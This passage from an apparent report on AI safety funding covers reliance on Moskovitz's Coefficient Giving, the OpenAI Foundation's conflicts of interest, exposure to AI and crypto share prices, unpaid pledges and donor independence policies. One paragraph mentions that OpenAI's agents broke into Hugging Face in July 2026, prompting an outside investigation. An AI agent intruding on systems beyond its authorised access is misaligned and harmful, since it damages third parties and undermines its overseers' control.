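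This is the best evidence that the smaller funders provide more than extra money. If Lightcone had closed, its software would not now be helping other donors divide tens of millions of dollars. Moskovitz has also returned to Lightcone as a customer.

But the replacement money was less reliable. MIRI had received very little from SFF's 2024 round, and most of its 2025 award depended on matching gifts, as did $500,000 of Lightcone's award. A group that loses a steady funder may survive on such awards, but it would struggle to promise staff three years of employment.

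### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the only other funder that might soon give as much as Coefficient. Its wealth is a stake of about a quarter of OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on Moskovitz for money.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people. Manifund expects this work to receive $250 million in 2026. Some of that will probably pay for defences such as disease detection, so the research groups that depend on Coefficient may receive much less than the full amount.

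The foundation wants to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. By late September 2026 it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million. It counts approved agreements towards the goal, whether or not it has paid them out. Only three people on the AI resilience team have been publicly named, and there is no way to apply for its AI safety money.

Its judgement is not fully independent of other funders' either. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease, and Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences. In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that Coefficient and the foundation chose many of the same subjects and compared notes. This is sensible for a new foundation that has to learn quickly, though it may lead both to miss the same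 things.

The greater worry is that the foundation may not support people who want to restrict OpenAI, because its wealth falls if OpenAI's value falls. Funding a campaign to halt the company's next model would create a conflict of interest that funding better pandemic detection does not. Outsiders can't judge this until the foundation publishes a list of grants.

### If AI shares fall

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked together at OpenAI's offices for six days. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, so philanthropy helped pay for this scrutiny of an AI company.

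According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, funding for investigating AI companies will increasingly depend on the value of those same companies. If AI shares fall, funders may have to cut their budgets just when outside checks are most needed.

The argument applies less to Coefficient's current money than to the donations still to come. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. In late 2025, Forbes India put his personal wealth at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion. Together, these would last about ten years without investment gains if Coefficient gave away roughly $2 billion a year, the amount it expected to give in 2026. The couple's Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million at the time, a small part of the total.

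That stake has probably grown a lot. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer, and KSL reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Facebook's owner, Meta, also spends heavily on AI, so an AI crash could reduce Moskovitz's Facebook wealth too.

Several smaller funders are more directly exposed to AI share prices. Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic all invested in Anthropic in 2021. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, they account for about $414 million of expected giving in 2026, roughly half of the $818 million that does not come from Moskovitz and Tuna. They do not publish how much of their wealth is in AI shares, so it is unclear how far their giving would fall if those shares lost value. Schmidt made most of his money at Google and could easily keep funding a $20 million programme.

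Gifts from Anthropic's staff would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on one company's share price. If these gifts replaced half of Coefficient's grants, AI safety would have hundreds more donors but might be more vulnerable to a crash in that price.

How much money the field needs after a crash also depends on why shares fell. If they fell because AI has stopped improving, the risk may fall too, and the field can manage with less. If they fell after a serious accident, there may be much more work to do.

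Cryptocurrency adds a different risk. A fall in the price of ether would reduce what Tallinn can give without necessarily affecting the OpenAI Foundation, so having both funders spreads the risk. The Future of Life Institute is less exposed because it has already sold nearly all of Buterin's tokens. The worst loss so far was the FTX Future Fund, which gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. When the FTX exchange collapsed, some grantees had to return money they had already received.

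### Announced money that did not arrive

The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the money does not seem to have materialised, and the figure is no longer on the fund's website.

At that level, the Navigation Fund would have been the fifth-largest funder in the 2025 table, ahead of the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences. It would have raised the effective number of funders from 1.8 to almost 2.0. A new donor of modest size can make a noticeable difference in such a concentrated field, so a broken promise also does significant harm.

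The AI Risk Mitigation Fund was slower to distribute money than its founders had suggested. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced it as a separate fund in 2023. Its website has never listed a grant, although the fund contributed about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons three years after the announcement. Charities should therefore wait for a signed agreement before hiring, and anyone measuring diversification should weigh past payments much more heavily than forecasts.

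### Refusing AI money or giving away the shares

Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, so its grantees can criticise Anthropic without wondering whether Astralis will lose a donor. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates it. This makes it more independent than most funders in both its funding and its judgement.

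This rule excludes a growing amount of potential funding. Anthropic's employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion to charity, and Astralis cannot accept any of it from them. Its other donors may also own AI shares through ordinary investment funds, so the rule protects Astralis much better from pressure than from a crash in AI share prices.

Coefficient works with donors from AI companies but by default gives its own shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars in these companies by the end of 2027, though the shares could end up worth much more or less.

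A donor who works at an AI company still has influence after giving away their shares. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," but Coefficient expects to advise more people with AI wealth, and it may hesitate to recommend that they fund their employer's harshest critics. Separately, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their older Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. They plan to use any large gains for their philanthropy, so their future giving still depends partly on Anthropic's success.
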